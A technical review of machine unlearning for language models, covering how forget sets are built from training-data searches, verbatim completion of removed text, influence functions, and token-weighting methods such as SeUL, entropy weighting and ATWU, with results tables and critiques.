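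In a 10-billion-token mix of text from a late stage of training for the OLMo 3 models, five-word matches cover 94.2% of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", and 25-word matches cover 56.4%, across at least 147 documents. The five-word figure is weak evidence of copying, because a large corpus contains many five-word phrases from almost any English text. But 25-word matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, so more than half of the song must appear in long quotations.

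The lyrics appear in many sources that look nothing like a lyrics website, including a Python file that stores them, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programming answer that uses the lines as filler text, and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. The median work in CLEANSLATE had 119 matching documents, and one had 45,338. These counts may be too low because the researchers checked at most 20 documents for each matching phrase.

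Copies of a new song's lyrics can appear in web data within weeks of its release. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and 50-word matches in a web snapshot from January 2025 already cover all of its lyrics.

Some of the text that matches a work is older than the work itself. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so seven-word matches cover about 20% of the song in a corpus collected before its release. Other new songs match older text because they use idioms, stock phrases or religious language. A curator who put the poem in the forget set would be targeting a work that nobody had complained about, but leaving it out might let the model keep completing the quoted lines.

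The densest parts of a footprint, especially choruses, tend to be the easiest to extract. Jha and colleagues treat this only as a correlation. A chorus also repeats within its own song, which makes it easier to predict regardless of how often other documents quote it.

### Turning requests into forget sets

Two of the curators in the experiments used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks texts by how often they contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. One of the two searched about 11% of OLMo 3's pretraining data, and the other searched the late-stage mix. A third curator searched the late-stage mix for the longest exact matches. All three took the top 100 results for each work and cut up to 128 windows from them.

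The researchers also built an "evaluation-aware" curator, which returns the windows used in the test. They use it to check what unlearning can do when no search is needed, and don't propose it for real use.

The table shows the average results for all six models with SimNPO. The first two columns give the reduction in extractable passages. The remaining columns give the change, in percentage points, on questions about the works and on six general tests.

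| Source of the forget set | Target passages | Passages to keep | Questions about works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Keyword search, late-stage mix | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact-match search, late-stage mix | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluation passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

None of the searches led to selective forgetting. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With keyword search on the pretraining data, OLMo-3-32B lost 43.1% of the target passages and 30.8% of the passages it was meant to keep, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9% and 51.2%. OLMo-3-7B lost only 1.0% and 2.9%.

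The searched text was training data for the OLMo models only, so the curators searched a substitute for the other four models. This can't be the main reason for the poor results, since OLMo-3-7B changed the least. A more likely problem is that the keyword curators cut windows from anywhere in a retrieved text of up to 2,000 characters. If a news story quotes one line of a song, most windows cut from the story contain only news.

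Unlearning with the evaluation passages as the forget set nearly ended verbatim reproduction, but it also involved far more training. For OLMo-3-32B, this forget set had 67,323 windows, compared with 2,737 from keyword search on the pretraining data. Each run made a fixed number of passes through its forget set, so the larger set meant about 25 times as many training steps. The gap between 21.4% and 99.4% therefore reflects the amount of training as well as the choice of text.

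Changing the unlearning method made as much difference as changing the curator. For three of the models, the next table gives the reduction in target passages, then the reduction in passages to keep.

| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Exact-match search, late-stage mix | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
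| Evaluation passages | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

With UNDIAL, text from a keyword search was enough to suppress nearly all the target passages. This doesn't show that UNDIAL is better than SimNPO, because UNDIAL was run at a stronger setting. It trained for two passes with full weight on the forget loss, while SimNPO trained for one pass with a weight of 0.125. No setting was selective. Every run that removed at least 90% of the target passages also removed at least 72% of the passages the model should have kept.

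Damage to general ability looks more avoidable. With the evaluation passages, these three models' average score on the general tests fell by 5.1 points under SimNPO but rose by 0.1 under UNDIAL.

Jha and colleagues suggest that the model forgot other works because the works share text. A simpler explanation is that the retain set contained 1,646 Wikipedia passages and no lyrics, so training did not reward the model for remembering other songs. The model could lower its training loss by becoming bad at reciting in general.

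Results for songs and books fit this explanation. With SimNPO and the evaluation passages, models lost 99.5% of the song passages and 66.9% of the book passages they were meant to keep. A request contained only one or two books on average, so shared phrases seem unlikely to explain the loss of two-thirds of the passages from other books. A run with other songs in the retain set would help settle the question.

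### Completing text that was removed from training

A match shows that the corpus contains a passage, but not that the model learned its answer from that passage. To test this, a researcher has to delete the matches and train the model again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did so with GPT-2-style models of up to 2.8 billion parameters:

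1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with a target passage, reduced this to about 1%. Both figures were fairly stable across model sizes.

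Near-duplicates explain many of these completions. Liu and colleagues searched for text similar to a random sample of the surviving passages, and for each passage they found near-copies that the filter had missed. Under stricter filters, more of the surviving passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that exact text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that only some of the tokens in a memorized passage depend on stored triggers, and that the model produces the rest by ordinary prediction.

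The 40% figure may not apply to every kind of text. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, software licences and other boilerplate were prominent among the memorized passages. The web contains many slightly different copies of such text, and popular songs are similar, but a private person's address may appear in only one or two places.

Unlearning methods are usually compared with a retrained model, but here the retrained model still reproduces much of the text the songwriter wanted removed. A method could therefore match that model exactly and still fail to satisfy the songwriter.

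Near-copies can also be deliberate. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 copies of a new text, with about half the tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then write out the original. Larger models generally needed less help, so exact matching may become less reliable as models improve. A search by meaning might catch more of these copies, but it would take too much computation for trillions of tokens, according to the slides for a talk on *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

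A model can also learn facts that researchers have tried to delete from its training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names, along with sentences that mentioned only the rarer names, and trained a second model. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell from 20.5% in the first model to 17.3% in the second.

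The fall is small partly because the second model got some new facts right, but by these figures, it also still answered correctly about 400 of the roughly 660 facts that the first model had. Each question had a fixed list of candidates, so the second model may have guessed some of these from the kinds of answers that are common. The deletion may also have missed mentions under other names.

### Estimating the influence of a training passage

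Influence functions are meant to measure directly the causal effect of a training example on a model's output. They estimate, without any retraining, how the output would change if developers removed that example and retrained the model.

Suppose that training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. Removing example $z$ moves that minimum slightly. To a first approximation, the weights shift by

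$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient for a query $z'$, such as the next line of a song, gives the change in the loss on that query. Apart from the factor $1/n$, this is the influence:

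$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z',\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

A large positive value means that the model would predict the line less well without the example.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model. With 7 billion parameters, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. A widely used approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with the Kronecker product of two small matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries to 34 million. Inverting the approximation also takes little computation, because the inverse is the Kronecker product of the two small matrices' inverses.

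The method still needs a gradient for every passage it scores. Computing gradients for the whole training set takes about as much arithmetic as one full pass of training, and unlearning was meant to avoid that much computation. *Influcoder* (2026) notes that the computation grows with both the number of queries and the number of training passages. Researchers therefore usually score only a sample.

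Influence functions now work on much larger models than they once did. *TiKMiX* (2025) reports that Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with 50 billion parameters in 2023, but says that scoring individual examples still takes too much computation for large-scale pretraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it scores their fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than the pretraining data.

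Tests that compare predictions with actual retraining have been smaller still. *STRIDE* (2026) used 256 subsets of the pretraining data to test predictions of how training data affects a model, with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters trained on up to 18.2 billion tokens. For the largest model, scores based on shared words had a correlation of only 0.09 with the measured effects. Measurement noise may partly explain the low correlation, but the result gives little support to the idea that similar wording identifies the training text responsible.

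### Whether influential passages contain the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the sentences from which a model learned a fact. They used facts that the full Wikipedia model had learned but the model trained on the filtered text had not, so the deleted sentences must have made the difference. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names in the fact. With K-FAC, 66% contained only one. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result from Ruis and colleagues, who studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

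These results are not necessarily errors, because a sentence that mentions Warsaw but not Poland could still make "Warsaw" a more likely answer. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows as models grow. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the keyword search method BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

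The theory also has weaknesses. The formula assumes training reached a true minimum, but developers of large models usually stop before then. The effect of removing one example also varies with the random choices made in training.

Duplicates are a more serious problem for unlearning. If a corpus contains 1,000 copies of a song, removing any one of them makes almost no difference because the other 999 remain. Each copy can therefore have a tiny influence even though together they taught the model the song. A curator who selected only passages with high individual influence might miss them all.

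### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

Someone asking for deletion can't see what a model has learned about them, so their request may leave out facts the model knows and include others it never learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both mistakes on Llama-2-7B with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The researchers taught the model ten facts about each author and requested the removal of five. In a separate run, they added to the request five facts per author that the model had never seen.

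The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer, before unlearning and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| Facts tested | Before | Request left out known facts | Request also added unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

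Facts left out of the request faded at about the same rate as facts about other authors, so unlearning five facts about a person had almost no specific effect on the other five. Adding unknown facts hardly improved the intended forgetting but did much more damage elsewhere. The damage is less striking in the text the model wrote, where the ROUGE-L score for the other authors was 0.640 without the unknown facts and 0.609 with them.

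Kim and colleagues explain both results with gradients. Write $g_F$ for the gradient of the average loss on the forget set, and $g_D$ for the gradient on some other set $D$. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta g_F$, so the loss on $D$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle$$

This is the influence formula without the Hessian. Unlearning the forget set also harms $D$ if the two gradients point the same way, but leaves $D$ unaffected if they are at right angles.

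To separate targeted forgetting from general damage, Kim and colleagues subtract the effect on facts about other authors. Let $g_{L+}$ be the gradient for known facts in the request, $g_{L-}$ for known facts left out of it, and $g_r$ for facts about other authors. The forgetting that spreads to the rest of what the model knows about a person is then

$$E\approx\eta\big(\langle g_{L+},g_{L-}\rangle-\langle g_{L+},g_r\rangle\big)$$

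This stayed close to zero throughout unlearning, while the corresponding measure for the requested facts rose sharply.

For the request with unknown facts, the forget-set gradient is an average of two parts. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the damage to other authors is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D_r)\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{L+},g_r\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{N+},g_r\rangle$$

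where $g_{N+}$ is the gradient for the unknown facts. The second term was much larger. One likely reason is that the gradient for a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1. The memorized answers start at about 0.995 and barely push the weights at first, while unknown answers push hard from the start. With nothing specific to remove, that push falls on whatever the answers share with other text.

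The same problem may affect CLEANSLATE's evaluation-aware curator. For Llama-3.1-8B, it trained on all 8,513 windows of the target works, although only 599 of them (7%) were extractable beforehand. The model may have partly learned some of the others, but most of the training targeted text it could not readily reproduce. This could account for some of the lost ability.

### Asking the model what it knows

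Kim and colleagues' remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It prompts the target model several times to list everything it can about a person. GPT-4o splits the replies into single facts and picks out those that call for a follow-up question, such as one about the publication year of a book mentioned in a reply. CONFS then turns the facts into questions, samples five answers to each from the target model, and drops the facts that these answers tend to contradict.

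On TOFU, CONFS produced 300 questions, compared with 400 in the true forget set. Only 43% of them matched a true fact, and together they covered 38% of that set. A simpler prompt for facts did much worse, at 9% and 18% respectively. The scoring was strict, because a single question had to cover everything in the original answer. In more than half of the cases counted as missing, CONFS had recovered at least part of the answer.

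Forget sets with fewer unknown facts also did less damage. With the simple prompt, 91% of the facts were outside the true forget set, and the loss on other authors rose by 3.53. The corresponding figures were 68% and 0.31 for RWKU's method of generating text, and 54% and 0.11 for CONFS. The three sets also differ in size and style, so the share of unknown facts may not explain the whole pattern.

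With gradient ascent, unlearning with CONFS made the model forget more than unlearning with the true forget set did (a ROUGE-L score of 0.374 against 0.542) and preserved more about other authors (0.847 against 0.566). If matching the model's knowledge were all that mattered, the true forget set should have done better on both measures. The format of the answers may matter as much as the match, since CONFS uses short answers about one fact each, while TOFU's answers are full sentences.

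Like a prompt test, CONFS can only list what appears in a handful of the model's replies, so a fact that comes up in one reply out of 100 will probably be missing from the forget set.

### Facts that share a passage

Even a complete forget set may be hard to use if the training text mixed the unwanted facts with others. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models 862 facts about 100 invented people, varying only how the training text presented them. They used gradient ascent to remove the unwanted facts and plotted how much the models retained against how much they forgot. The area under the curve is 0.5 if wanted and unwanted facts disappear at the same rate, and higher if the unwanted facts disappear faster.

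| Training text | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence for each fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three wordings of each fact to forget | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings of each fact to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs that mix facts to forget and keep | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Paragraphs, forgetting everything about a person | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Mixed paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 |

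Paraphrasing the facts to forget made them harder to remove. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the wording, but using three wordings also tripled the number of times each fact was mentioned in training, so frequency may explain part of the effect. Paraphrasing every fact helped slightly, which they take as a sign that the models had organized the facts better.

The paragraph results matter more for curation. When a paragraph ran wanted and unwanted facts together, gradient ascent removed both at about the same rate, even though the forget set listed only the unwanted ones. Putting each fact in its own sentence within the same paragraph restored most of the selectivity. The effect was weaker on TOFU, where gradient ascent scored 0.58 on mixed paragraphs and 0.63 on separate paraphrased facts.

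All these models learned the facts in fine-tuning, so pretraining might produce a different pattern. If the pattern carries over, even a perfect search of the corpus would not be enough. A biography on Wikipedia often gives a person's birthplace, family and career in the same few sentences, and a developer can't rewrite those sentences after the model has learned from them. The developer can still choose which words in the forget set the unlearning method trains against.

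## Choosing which words to unlearn within a text

After finding the documents to unlearn, a developer still has to decide which words in them to train against. One of TOFU's answers about Carmen Montenegro's parents includes "her mother worked as a Waiter/Waitress, while her father was an Optometrist". Only the two occupations are specific to her. The remaining words, such as "worked as a" and "while", are ordinary English that the model needs for other subjects. In other answers, the specific part is a name or a date.

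Gradient ascent trains against all these words alike. This can damage the model's general ability, and it can also fail to remove the fact, as with the authors' full names in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

### A weight for every token

A developer can give each token $x_t$ of a forget-set text $x$ its own weight $z_{x,t}$, usually between 0 and 1. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, write the resulting loss as

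$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)=\sum_{x\in D_r}\sum_t\ell_r(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_t z_{x,t}\,\ell_f(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

A weight of 0 leaves a token out of the forget loss. If every weight is 1, the formula is the standard loss. For example, with these weights and $\ell_f=\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, the token terms add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, which gives gradient difference.

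Weighting tokens in NPO needs more care because its loss depends on the probability of the whole answer and doesn't split into a sum over tokens. Yüce and colleagues put the weights inside NPO's comparison with the base model and rescale them, so equal weights give back ordinary NPO. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, instead apply NPO's formula to each token separately. They state that weights of 1 recover the original method, but for NPO those weights give a different loss.

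### Marking spans and words in advance

An early method, SeUL, trains only against chosen spans of text. *Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang behind LAW) describes two ways to choose them. The first, which takes fewer resources, selects tokens to which the original model gives a low probability, assuming that private details are rarer than common knowledge. It also includes tokens that lie between two selected ones. The second, which is more accurate, has ChatGPT mark the sensitive spans and then rate each one without seeing the rest of the text. It then drops the spans with the lowest rating.

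In one experiment, several models were trained to forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B correctly predicted 58.2% of the sensitive tokens. Training against whole passages reduced this to 22.3%, and training against only selected spans within them reduced it to 12.3%. The model's perplexity on dialogue rose from 9.0 to 21.0 with whole passages, but only to 16.3 with spans.

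The low-probability rule will miss details that the model has memorized well, and these most need unlearning. Llama-2-7B predicted 73.2% of all tokens correctly, so the sensitive tokens were only somewhat harder to predict.

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) sort every word into "unwanted" or "general". They use either ChatGPT-4o or DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. With DistilBERT, they hide one word at a time and count it as general if the model guesses it correctly. The rule is crude, because an ordinary word like "respectable" can be as hard to guess as "Optometrist".

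ChatGPT labelled TOFU's forget set in a few minutes. DistilBERT took a few hours on the much longer texts in MUSE. Using ChatGPT means sending the text to an outside company, which is awkward if someone has asked for the text to be removed for privacy reasons.

Separating the words was not enough to protect the model. When forgetting 10 of TOFU's authors, NPO lowered the model's general usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11, and NPO with ChatGPT's labels still lowered it to about 0.20. Zhou and colleagues therefore added an ordinary training loss on the general words. They also replaced NPO with a loss that directly lowers the unwanted words' raw scores, since a model can make a word less probable by raising the scores of all the others. When forgetting 20 authors, the full method had the best forget quality of the methods they tested and kept usefulness at about 70%.

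The results on MUSE were less clear. On the news articles, the new method scored 54.7 on questions about the forgotten text, compared with 53.0 for SimNPO and 31.7 for a retrained model. It did much better on the privacy measure, where 0 is ideal, scoring −6 against −97 for SimNPO. On the Harry Potter books, both methods removed nearly all the target text, but the new method kept less of the other knowledge (40.2 against 52.7 for SimNPO).

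### Signals from the model's own predictions

In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) avoid outside labels by using entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. After "her father was an", many occupations are possible, so entropy is high. After "worked as", the next word is almost certainly "a". For an answer of $n$ tokens, where token $i$ has entropy $H_i$, the weight is

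$$\omega_i=\frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}$$

The weights always sum to $n$, so the method redistributes the forget loss without changing the total weight. It requires little extra computation, because training already produces the probabilities needed to calculate entropy, but the developer has to tune a temperature setting for each model and forget set.

With 20 authors to forget, the entropy method reached a forget quality of 0.32 on a 1-billion-parameter model, against 0.09 for NPO, and 0.47 on a 3-billion-parameter model, against 0.08. It also did less damage to the models' general usefulness. On Llama-2-7B, NPO reached 0.47 and the entropy method only 0.01, which is below the usual pass mark of 0.05, though the model lost less of its usefulness with the entropy method (1.8% against 6.3%).

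The best evidence for the entropy method is the drop in the probability of the answer-bearing words. In the smallest model, this probability fell from 0.957 to 0.415, the same as in the retrained model, while NPO left it at 0.568. The method's advantage was small on WMDP's biology questions, where it scored 36.5%, compared with 37.3% for NPO and 39.8% for gradient difference, with settings chosen to give every method similar general ability.

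Wu and Zhou measure how much each word of the answer depends on the question. They hide the nouns in the question and calculate

$$\Delta_i=\big|\log\pi_\theta(x_i\mid\text{question})-\log\pi_\theta(x_i\mid\text{question with nouns hidden})\big|$$

Without Montenegro's name, the model should assign "Optometrist" a much lower probability, while the probability of "was an" should hardly change. The final score weights this difference at 70% and entropy at 30%. In the main version, only the top 20% of tokens enter the forget loss. The method needs one extra pass through the model for each text and a program that identifies nouns. It may also give high scores to words that an answer repeats from the question. Hiding "Carmen Montenegro" makes her name in the answer harder to predict too, so the name may score highly even though it reveals no new information.

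On Llama-2-7B, token selection improved both forgetting and retention for all four methods that Wu and Zhou tried. With NPO, it lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.21 to 0.08 and raised it on the retain set from 0.47 to 0.66. On hazardous knowledge, most of the benefit was in retained ability. For Qwen3-8B with NPO, selection lowered the biology score from 42.6% to 40.8% and raised the MMLU score from 57.1% to 61.6%.

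### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou explain these gains with a theoretical argument. Let $g_i$ be the gradient from token $i$ and $\hat g=\sum_i\omega_i g_i$ the combined update. Suppose that changing the weights in certain directions, $U$, removes the fact, and that changes in all other directions, $U^\perp$, mainly disturb other abilities. With $P$ for the part of an update that lies in a given set of directions, the signal-to-noise ratio is

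$$\text{SNR}(\hat g)=\frac{\|P_U\,\hat g\|^2}{\|P_{U^\perp}\,\hat g\|^2}$$

They assume that a small set of tokens $K$ have average gradients lying entirely in $U$, and that all other tokens have average gradients lying entirely in $U^\perp$. If $\rho$ limits how strongly the noise from different tokens is correlated, then for a text of $T$ tokens

$$\mathbb{E}\|P_{U^\perp}\hat g\|^2\le\big(1+\rho(T-1)\big)\sum_i\omega_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\|P_{U^\perp}g_i\|^2$$

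Training only on the tokens in $K$ keeps the expected signal and removes the noise from the other tokens. For example, if 4 tokens of a 20-token answer carry the fact and every token is equally noisy, training on those 4 alone lowers the upper bound on the noise by a factor of five. In general, the signal-to-noise ratio improves roughly in proportion to $T/|K|$, where $T$ is the total number of tokens.

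Wu and Zhou assumed that real gradients divide this way without proving it, and they did not measure how much of each token's gradient lies in $U$. Their comparison also uses upper limits on the noise, and the noise itself need not rise or fall with those limits.

Their experiments give indirect support. Selecting 20% of tokens worked best, while 10% left too much of the knowledge and 60% gave results close to training on every token. But they don't report selecting 20% of tokens at random, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right tokens.

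Results from Zhou and colleagues count against part of this assumption. When they trained with NPO only against the unwanted words, the loss on the general words in the same answers also rose. This should not have happened if the unwanted words' gradients lay entirely in directions that remove the fact. Perhaps only a few tokens contribute much to forgetting, but training against them still damages the model's ordinary language.

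### Conflict with the retain set

Yüce and colleagues define the right tokens by what happens to the rest of the model. If the model can stop predicting a token without doing worse on the retain set, the token is specific to the forgotten material. Write $R(\theta)$ for the retain loss and $R^*$ for its lowest possible value. With $\ell_f^i$ for the forget loss on token $i$ and $\ell_f^{\min}$ for its lowest possible value, the conflict is

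$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\Big[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_f^i(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\Big]$$

A token's conflict with the retain set should be near zero for "Optometrist" and large for "her". Calculating it directly would mean training a model for every token, so ATWU, a method by Yüce and colleagues, learns token weights during unlearning. A scorer with a single vector $w$ turns the model's activation $h$ at each token into a weight, $\sigma(w\cdot h)$. Training alternates between the model and the scorer, and a penalty keeps the average weight near a share that the developer chooses. Because the total weight is limited, the loss is lowest when the weight falls on the tokens that conflict least with the retain set. Yüce and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this procedure selects only the right tokens if these are cleanly separated from the others and the chosen share isn't too high.

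The method needs no labels and little extra computation, but it needs a reasonably large forget set. Its overall score is forgetting, measured as the percentage fall in a judge model's worst score across several rewordings of each question, minus the percentage of retained ability lost. With 20 TOFU authors to forget, the method scored 91.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 85.9 for RMU and 62.8 for SimNPO. With only two authors, it scored 50.0, well below the 70.6 of a method that trains the model to refuse. With ten real people from RWKU, it scored 58.7 on a smaller model, which lost 22.7% of its retained ability. All these results come from single runs.

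### What perfect labels achieve

Yüce and colleagues also ran unlearning with the word labels released by Zhou and colleagues, to test how well it could work if the words were selected perfectly. The table shows their results on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 authors to forget. The saturating loss multiplies $\log p$ by $p^\beta$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push weakens as the token becomes unlikely.

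| How tokens were chosen | Forget loss | Forgetting | Retained ability lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Gradient difference | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Low probability (SeUL) | Gradient difference | 42.6 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
| Entropy | Gradient difference | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| Retain conflict | Gradient difference | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Perfect labels | Gradient difference | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
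| All tokens | Saturating | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Retain conflict | Saturating | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| Retain conflict | Saturating, modified | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| Perfect labels | Saturating | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

Perfect labels alone improved the combined score by about 15 points, the better loss alone by about 17, and the two together by 61. Better selection therefore helps a great deal, but only with the loss that stops at the right point. With the plain loss, selecting words by entropy worked as well as using perfect labels, so better selection would not have raised the score.

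The retain-conflict scorer matched the labels better than any other automatic method, but under the plain loss it scored lowest of the four ways of selecting tokens. Much of its lead comes from the modified loss, which also puts the learned weight in the exponent $\beta$. With that loss, perfect labels would add only about eight points.

The saturating loss reaches its minimum at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 0.87 at the value of $\beta$ chosen for ATWU on TOFU. A model that stopped there would still give the answer most of the time. But ATWU's strong forgetting suggests that its code treats $p^\beta$ as a fixed weight when it computes the gradient, as earlier methods with this loss do.

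"Perfect" is also too strong for the labels, because researchers disagree about which words carry a fact. The entropy method's AUC, a ranking score for which 0.5 is chance, was at least 0.72 against the labels that Koh and colleagues preferred, and about 0.67 against those in Yüce and colleagues' test. It fell to 0.58 against key words that Koh and colleagues had a fine-tuned model extract. For the answer about Montenegro's parents, one set of labels included "mother" and "father" and another didn't. Either choice is defensible, since the occupations mean little unless the reader knows which parent had which.

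### Rewording, long documents and implied facts

Yüce and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether the knowledge stayed hidden. They reworded each question and also placed questions and answers from the retain set before it. This harder test changed how some methods ranked. On the smallest model, NPO scored 54.6 and the entropy method 39.4, whereas the entropy method had done better in Koh and colleagues' own comparison. On RWKU, the score used to choose the learning rate also included that benchmark's fixed adversarial prompts. None of the experiments above used an automatic prompt search, and Wu and Zhou acknowledge that they tested neither adversarial prompts nor relearning.

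Such tests matter more for selective unlearning than for ordinary unlearning, because selective unlearning trains against fewer tokens. Weighting by entropy puts most of the weight on "Opt", the first piece of "Optometrist", since the rest of the word is easy to predict after that. If unlearning mainly suppresses "Opt", the model could still finish the word when a sample happens to start with that piece, as happened with the price of a driving test in the repeated-sampling experiments.

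The only test on very long documents used MUSE's Harry Potter books, while the other experiments used short answers, passages or paragraphs. Each Harry Potter text has about 175,000 words, too many for ChatGPT-4o to read at once, so Zhou and colleagues had to use DistilBERT instead. DistilBERT can read only about 500 tokens at a time, so it can't use anything from earlier chapters. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether better labels would have improved the poor result on these books.

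No experiment covered facts that a reader has to infer from several sentences. For example, a biography might give an author's age when her first novel appeared and, in a later paragraph, the year it was published. A reader can work out roughly when she was born, but a method that looks for the word carrying that fact would fail because no word states it. Wu and Zhou expect their scores to be less precise even when a text merely uses pronouns or indirect references.

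Paragraphs that mix wanted and unwanted facts pose a related problem, which these experiments also didn't test. Entropy and hidden nouns can separate a fact from ordinary language, but they can't identify which fact someone asked to remove. Conflict with the retain set helps only if the wanted fact also appears there. An annotator who knows the request could tell which fact to remove, so some labelling by people or a capable language model may be hard to avoid.
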